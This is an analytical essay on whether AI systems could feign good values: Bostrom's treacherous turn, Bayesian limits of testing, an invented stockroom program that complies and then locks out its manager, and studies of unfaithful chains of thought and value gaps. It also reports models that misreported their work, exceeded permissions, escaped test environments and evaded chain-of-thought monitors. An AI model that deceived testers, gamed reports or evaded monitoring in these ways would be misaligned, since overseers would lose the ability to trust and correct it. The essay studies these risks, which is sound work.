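An AI that fears being switched off could also change its own goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that considers promising its programmers to look after them. It realises that they would not believe it, because it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give human wishes the same weight as paperclips, and makes the code easier for people to understand. It does this because it will make more paperclips with half its effort than it would if it were switched off. It no longer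 wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

This machine adopts good values for an insincere reason, as a means to making paperclips, but it becomes sincere because those values then govern what it does. The plan makes sense only if the programmers can check that the change is real, because otherwise the machine would do better to fake it.

### What good conduct tells an observer

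Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after someone has seen new evidence. For a machine that has just passed a test, it is

P(sincere | pass) = P(pass | sincere) × P(sincere) / P(pass)

The vertical line means "given", so P(pass | sincere) is the chance that a sincere machine passes. If 90 of 100 machines are sincere, 10 are insincere, and both kinds have a 99% chance of passing, then on average 89.1 sincere machines and 9.9 insincere ones pass. Sincere machines make up 90% of those that pass, the same percentage as before the test. A thousand further tests would not change this percentage if both kinds remained equally likely to pass each one.

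The result assumes only two kinds of machine. Suppose instead that, of 100 machines, 60 are sincere, 10 are insincere and 30 are so clumsy or openly harmful that they always fail. If the other 70 all pass, a machine that passes has an 86% chance of being sincere, up from 60%, but its chance of being insincere has also risen, from 10% to 14%. The test usefully eliminates the bad machines that cannot or do not pretend, but it does not help anyone tell sincere machines from insincere ones.

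The value of testing also depends on how well the insincere machines pretend, so testing works worst on the smarter machines that Bostrom was worried about. Suppose again that 90 machines are sincere and 10 are insincere, and that the sincere ones always pass while the others give themselves away in 2% of tests, independently each time. After 100 tests, only about 13% of the insincere machines will still have a clean record, and a machine with a clean record has only a 1.5% chance of being insincere. If smarter machines gave themselves away in 0.01% of tests, the same 100 tests would leave that chance at 9.9%, barely below the original 10%.

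This applies to the comparative moral Turing test and to Moor's test of persuasive justifications, since both judge a machine by its answers. EthEl could have taken either test with no representation of what the examiners would do with the result and no preference about it. A machine with the goal of being released would have a reason to give the answers it expected the examiners to approve. A sincere machine might even do worse than this one, because it would sometimes give an honest answer that the examiners disliked.

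### Danaher's objection

Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument may prove too much, and he compares it with a move in the philosophy of religion. One argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose. William Rowe's example is a deer that dies in a forest fire with nobody there. Since the suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, Rowe and others infer that it probably isn't, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it.

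Sceptical theists reject this inference. They hold that humans understand only a little of what is good and how good and evil depend on each other, so God may have reasons we cannot grasp. Critics reply that this scepticism is hard to limit to God's reasons. If a sceptical theist finds an injured child tied to a tree in a wood, she must allow that the child's suffering might be necessary for some greater good, so her view gives her no confident reason to help. The critics think she should help, and they use the case to argue that she should give up her view.

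On Danaher's account, Bostrom also denies that we can infer how things are from how they seem, in this case that a machine is benevolent because it appears to be. He also appeals to a mind so superior to ours that we can't follow its plans. The doubt may spread similarly. If a machine might hide its abilities, Danaher asks, how does anyone know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson has not already become superintelligent and decided to wait?

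Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the treacherous turn commits Bostrom to absurd beliefs, and that engineers should go on trusting the careful testing that has served them well. The other is that Bostrom is right but hasn't gone far enough, so people should stop all AI research and hope it is not already too late. Danaher does not choose between them. He concludes that participants in the debate still have to agree on a standard for judging what is possible or probable for a superintelligence.

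Danaher mentions that other critics had been less friendly. In 2012 Bringsjord and two co-authors wrote that belief in the singularity, the idea that machines will soon far surpass us, was a matter of faith. Bringsjord had helped propose the hospital robots and had supervised the lying machine. So at least one leading machine ethicist knew the literature on superintelligence and argued against it.

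### Replies to the objection

Bostrom gives a specific reason why a particular kind of machine would behave differently later. Danaher compares Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the sun does not respond to what astronomers expect. Bostrom's reason applies only if the machine has an aim to hide, understands its testers and can plan around them. Watson answered quiz questions and had no known ability to do any of this. One can therefore distrust machines that might have these abilities without distrusting every car and thermostat.

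One can also accept the treacherous turn without accepting Bostrom's wider conclusion. Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser would hide its values until it was nearly sure of winning. But he did not think machines were likely to become powerful very suddenly, and he thought that their not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied more directly in 2016, in a passage that the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* quotes. He argued that a machine with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because webs of lies quickly become complicated. In the Bayesian calculation, this would mean that insincere machines are rare and often give themselves away. An AI with bad values would probably reveal them clumsily before it learned to hide them, which others have called a "sordid stumble".

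Goertzel's reply is plausible for a machine that has to keep up a detailed false story with many people, but weaker for one that only has to do its job well until a certain date. The Alignment Forum entry adds that many tasks reward a machine for being more capable, while few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human. A machine could therefore become good at predicting what people approve of without adopting it as a goal.

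Engineers can also look inside the machine. Suppose an inspection detects 80% of insincere machines and wrongly accuses 5% of sincere ones. If 90 machines are sincere and 10 are insincere, an average of 85.5 sincere machines and 2 insincere ones will get a clean report. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a machine is insincere from 10% to 2.3%. If both kinds are equally likely to pass tests of behaviour, no number of those tests could lower that chance.

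Bostrom anticipated this reply. In passages that Danaher quotes, he writes that an AI might realise that its programmers were monitoring its code and "adjust its thinking accordingly". There may be a brief moment, which Bostrom calls the conception of deception, when the AI has realised that it should hide its plans but hasn't yet hidden them. After that, it might disguise its planning as a harmless process. Yudkowsky designed his flight recorder to catch such a moment.

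But this answer assumes an AI that can control how its own thoughts appear to an inspector. EthEl could not rearrange its clauses, and most programs cannot choose what a debugger will display. Inspection therefore provides strong evidence about simple machines and weaker evidence as a machine learns more about its own workings. This also limits Danaher's objection, because Bostrom's argument leaves much evidence of safety intact.

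Experiments offer another kind of evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of hidden goals, because many studies report only that a system sometimes behaves imperfectly. A better experiment would include a control condition, as in the test that changed only the shop robot's estimate of whether an inspector was watching. But if a system behaves the same in both conditions, it may be sincere, or it may have worked out that both were tests.

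### Whether the machine has to learn

In Bostrom's story, the AI's decision to pretend does not depend on how it came by its abilities, although it improves itself and presumably learns as it goes. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI counts as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. Choosing a plan for that reason requires a goal, a model of the people involved and the ability to plan. Boella and van der Torre's rule-based agents already had all three in simple form.

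An invented stockroom program shows how little is necessary. A hospital wants to avoid empty shelves, so a careless programmer tells the program to have as many boxes as possible left at the end of the month. There are 100 boxes, and the wards will place 20 orders of 5 boxes each. The program can fill an order or refuse it, and it has three readable rules about the manager:

- If the program refuses an order while the manager controls the locks, the manager replaces it and fills all the orders by hand.
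- After the program has filled three orders, the manager gives it sole control of the locks.
- Once the program has sole control, nobody can override a refusal.

The program compares its plans. Filling every order leaves no boxes, and neither does refusing the first order, because the manager takes over. Filling three orders and refusing the rest leaves 85 boxes, so the program fills three orders promptly and then locks the door.

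This is a planned treacherous turn. To the wards, the program seems to be trying to supply them, but it fills their orders only because of what the manager will do next. No line of the code mentions deception, and an inspector who read the rules one at a time might see nothing wrong with any of them. But if the inspector asked the program to print its whole plan before the first order, the refusals would be listed from the fourth order onwards. The program could not hide them, because it has no action that alters the printout.

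The stockroom program turns because the manager gives it control of the locks, without ever becoming smarter. In Bostrom's story, by contrast, the AI gets its opportunity by growing more intelligent, and learning is one way it could do so. Learning could also give a machine an aim, or a model of its overseers, that nobody had written down.

Learning may make a treacherous turn possible, but it does not make one inevitable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on hidden behaviour in AI systems, describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers used simple environments in which a signal or another agent represented the observer, and they set the rewards to favour a turn. None of the agents learned to make one, but the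 researchers could easily insert the behaviour by tampering with the training data or having an agent imitate examples.

The environments were simple, so the negative result is weak evidence about more capable machines. It does show that a reward for pretending is not enough if the agent never finds the strategy. The stockroom program avoids this problem because its programmer has already supplied rules for how the manager will react, and it can compare every plan in advance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that two agents with the same goal can differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one is good at modelling the people who control it. If the programmer deleted the three rules about the manager, the stockroom program would still have the goal of keeping its boxes, but it would have no reason to fill the first three orders.

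## Language models, whose motives nobody wrote

The stockroom program locks out the manager because of an aim that a careless programmer typed in. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network with billions of numerical weights, and no line of its code states its aim. Engineers first adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text. They then adjust the weights further so that the network produces more of the answers that people, or programs standing in for people, rate highly. If the model has aims, they are in the weights, where they are harder to read than EthEl's four clauses.

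### Why approved answers do not settle the aim

The ratings apply to what the model writes. If two settings of the weights produce the same answer to every training question, they get the same ratings, however different the processes behind the answers are. Which setting the engineers end up with therefore depends on other things, such as where the adjustments started.

Engineers could train a language model on EthEl's problem by giving it a nurse's written account of each refusal and having ethicists rate its advice. The model might learn to weigh harm, benefit and autonomy, or to predict which advice ethicists like. It might also learn to recommend trying again whenever the account describes a psychological problem, such as denial or depression, and accepting the refusal otherwise. That shortcut gives the right answer in all four cases from which the Andersons' algorithm learned its rule,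 but the wrong one when false rumours lead a patient to refuse a medicine that would save her life.

A nurse's account is ordinary prose, unlike the three score differences from which the Andersons' algorithm learned, and it may contain clues about what the reader hopes to hear or whether the case is an exercise. Ratings can even reward a model more for predicting the raters' judgements than for giving the right advice. If tired ethicists misjudge 3 answers in 100, a model that always gives the right advice gets 97 good ratings, and one that predicts what the ethicists will approve gets 100.

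*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which concerns trained models that pursue objectives of their own, introduced the term "deceptive alignment" for the most worrying version of this problem. In its glossary, an internally aligned model has adopted the training objective as its own, while a corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever it understands that objective to be. A deceptively aligned model has a different objective but knows enough about the training objective "to seem more fit" than it is, so it could earn the same ratings as the other two.

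The deceptively aligned model meets the first two conditions for insincerity, with the training process as its judge. Its aim differs from the one it displays, and it has an internal representation of what the judge rewards. The glossary only implies the third condition, that the model behaves well in order to influence the judge. Experiments have since found trained models conforming for strategic reasons, although researchers disagree about how to interpret the results.

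### Explanations that training has shaped

When a physician asks EthEl for its reason, the program prints the clause that applied. When asked the same question, a language model generates more text, and engineers have trained it to generate text that people approve of. Many recent models also generate a "chain of thought", a series of written steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps faithful if they correspond to the process that produced the answer.

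Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured faithfulness in 12 models from nine developers, using types of hint from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a general test covering 57 subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. It answered each question once without a hint and then six more times, each with a different kind of hint pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the first model's working openly relied on the hint.

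Hints in words influenced 10,276 answers, about a third of the runs that contained one. The working acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. In the other 30%, a reader would have seen a line of reasoning that left out what had apparently changed the answer. (The sixth hint put the wrong answer first in the list of options. It influenced only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these figures.)

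| What the hint told the model | Answers influenced | Working acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer. | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer. | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer. | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation. | 3,232 | 79.4% |

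The rate also varied between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with their size.

The models acknowledged the hint about the stolen answer key most often, though a model that hid its reasons to look good would presumably hide that one first. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Simple concealment explains neither result. However, Young's hint about the stolen key included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have encouraged models to mention it.

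Chance may also explain part of the pattern. A model that changes its answer for an unrelated reason will sometimes land on the hinted option, and its working would then be accurate without mentioning the hint. Such coincidences matter most when a hint has little effect. The hint about an earlier conversation influenced only 11% of the runs in which it appeared, compared with 54% for the stolen key, so coincidences could make up a larger share of its 650 cases and lower the rate at which the working mentions it.

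The results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's other method first searched the working for telltale phrases, and used a panel of three language models only when it found none. This raised the overall rate to 82.6%. The rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion.

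A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and "systematically suppress" it in what they tell the user. That goes beyond the evidence, because the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room to explain how the model chose it, though a user who reads only the reply will still usually see no sign of the hint.

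A model's written working can be unfaithful even when the question contains no planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports this on unaltered standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine, citing sources and tributaries in one case and total length in the other. Its working cannot be the real reason for both answers. Models trained to write out their reasoning were more faithful overall, but not perfectly so.

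Some researchers have tried to make language models' justifications reliable in the way EthEl's were. According to Young, Lyu and colleagues translate a question into a symbolic form, such as a short program, and solve it in that form, so that the printed steps produce the answer. This works for problems that someone can state formally, but it is much harder to apply to a frightened patient's reasons for refusing surgery. A mistake in the translation would also carry through to the answer.

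Unfaithful working is weak evidence of insincerity, because a model that follows a hint without mentioning it may not be hiding anything. The part of the network that writes the explanation may lack accurate information about what changed the answer. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that incomplete working may still help people detect dangerous behaviour. But inspectors can't treat a model's stated reason as the principle that governs it, the way they can with EthEl.

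### Values that models state and values they act on

Researchers can also compare a model's stated values with its choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) borrow two terms from economics for this in *Alignment Revisited*. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions about particular situations.

For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models. They used a language model to turn 1,040 short questions into more than 10,000 detailed dilemmas, and tested models on 3,000 of them. In one dilemma, an AI has been faking test results while developing treatments for incurable diseases. Exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally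 ill patients. The model under test has to decide whether to hide the deception in its report.

Each dilemma offers two actions, and another model had labelled the values that support each one. When a model picks an action, the values behind it win a point against the values behind the alternative. Chiu and colleagues turned these wins and losses into a ranking with Elo, the chess rating system. To get the stated ranking, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions, such as which of two values was more important to uphold.

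They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If *d* is the difference between a value's two positions and *n* is the number of values, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For 16 values this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/680. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither model's stated ranking helped predict its choices. Much of this comes from privacy, which both models ranked 14th when asked but first in their choices. That difference of 13 places lowers each correlation by 169/680, or about 0.25.

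If this is hypocrisy, it is an unusual kind, because people who profess values for show usually exaggerate their commitment, whereas these models understated how much weight they gave to privacy. The experiment did not vary who was judging the answers, so it cannot show that either ranking was a performance. The "revealed" choices were also only answers to questions about imaginary situations. And a value can gain points because it accompanies an action that the model prefers for some other reason.

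*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the discrepancy depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. Chiu and colleagues had made the models choose one of two options every time. Mahajan's team tested 24 models and, in some conditions, also let them answer that the values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. The team left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

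| Neutral answers allowed | Agreement between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Differed greatly from model to model |
| Only in questions about values | Much higher, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In questions about values and in dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models can answer neutrally about values, the comparisons on which they have no firm preference drop out, and their remaining answers predict their choices fairly well. In the dilemmas, though, many models answered neutrally so often that few choices remained for building a ranking. Some of the apparent contradiction between models' stated values and their choices therefore came from forcing them to rank values they had no settled order for, and a model cannot misreport an order it does not have.

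Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking into its standing instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably help, and the Claude models' choices moved further from their stated rankings. Unlike EthEl's principle, a principle in a language model's instructions is more text for the model to respond to, and the model's weights determine how much difference it makes.

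### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it also went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work.

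Such a false report is closer to insincerity than anything in the experiments with hints, because it concerns the model's own conduct and its reader may be deciding whether to trust the model. Still, the public accounts do not explain why the reports were false. The model might have lost track of a long task, or training might have rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. Researchers could test whether the model was misleading its readers on purpose by changing only what it is told about whether anyone will check the report, as in the test of the shop robot.

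Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause and use training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rewarding accurate reports should produce more of them where someone can check their accuracy. But this again selects outputs, so a model that had learned to be accurate only when someone was likely to check would earn the same rewards as an honest one.

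In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous release, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading people or programs that monitored its chain of thought.

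These findings make good test results harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently outside the test. But the quoted results are stronger evidence that models can evade monitoring than that they tend to do so unasked.

### What the sceptics dispute

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers recorded such moments as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Much of Nim's other signing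 was begging, including one "sentence" of 16 signs in which he repeatedly asked for an orange.

A language model also acts only when prompted, and the prompt can suggest the behaviour that researchers then report. Summerfield's group discusses a story in which GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

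Their objection to many experiments amounts to a doubt about the third condition, that the model chooses its conduct for its effect on a judge. Researchers often give a model two conflicting goals and treat one of the results as sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but is also given information that another is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between them, but if it wavers in the same way between finishing some maths problems and shutting itself down, people conclude that it wants to survive. In both cases it may be responding to contradictory instructions. Similarly, a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and one call isn't enough to tell which.

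Summerfield and colleagues also question some of the evidence for the second condition, that the model represents a judge. In one study, models could often tell whether a transcript came from a test, and the researchers concluded that the models knew when they were being tested. Summerfield's group points out that a program can learn to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, a model could recognise transcripts of tests without representing that someone is assessing its current conversation. The objection is fair to that study, but it would not apply to an experiment in which a model changed its own conduct when signs of a test appeared.

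The most radical doubt concerns the first condition. Summerfield and colleagues, drawing on work by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, describe language models as role-play machines with no single identity of their own. When a good actor plays a gangster convincingly, the audience learns nothing about what the actor wants. On this view, pretending requires a true self hidden behind the false one. If a model only plays whatever part its prompt suggests, it has no governing aim that could differ from the one it professes.

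Researchers who take scheming seriously can accept much of this and still deny that an aim requires a stable character. If a prompt casts a model as a financial adviser who secretly earns commission, the commission may determine its advice throughout the conversation. That is enough to meet the first condition, although the aim lasts only as long as the role. An inspector could find such an aim in the prompt. It would be harder to find if training had made the role habitual, and a model whose aim persisted across conversations would have more opportunity to wait, as the AI does in Bostrom's story.

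Summerfield's group does not claim that scheming is impossible. They concede that the comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly. They answer the objection that models' chains of thought plainly show scheming by saying that this evidence is suggestive, but that the text may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. Young's results support their caution, but also make an innocent-looking chain of thought less reassuring.

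They wrote in July 2025, when much of the evidence came from invented scenarios. Since then, Engadget reports, OpenAI has admitted that its agents escaped from isolated test environments and broke into other organisations' websites and services, including Australia's public health insurance system. A model with internet access can do real damage even if it is only playing a role. These incidents show that models also misbehave outside contrived stories, but they are weaker evidence about hidden aims, because a break-in does not establish that the agents had behaved well beforehand in order to win trust.
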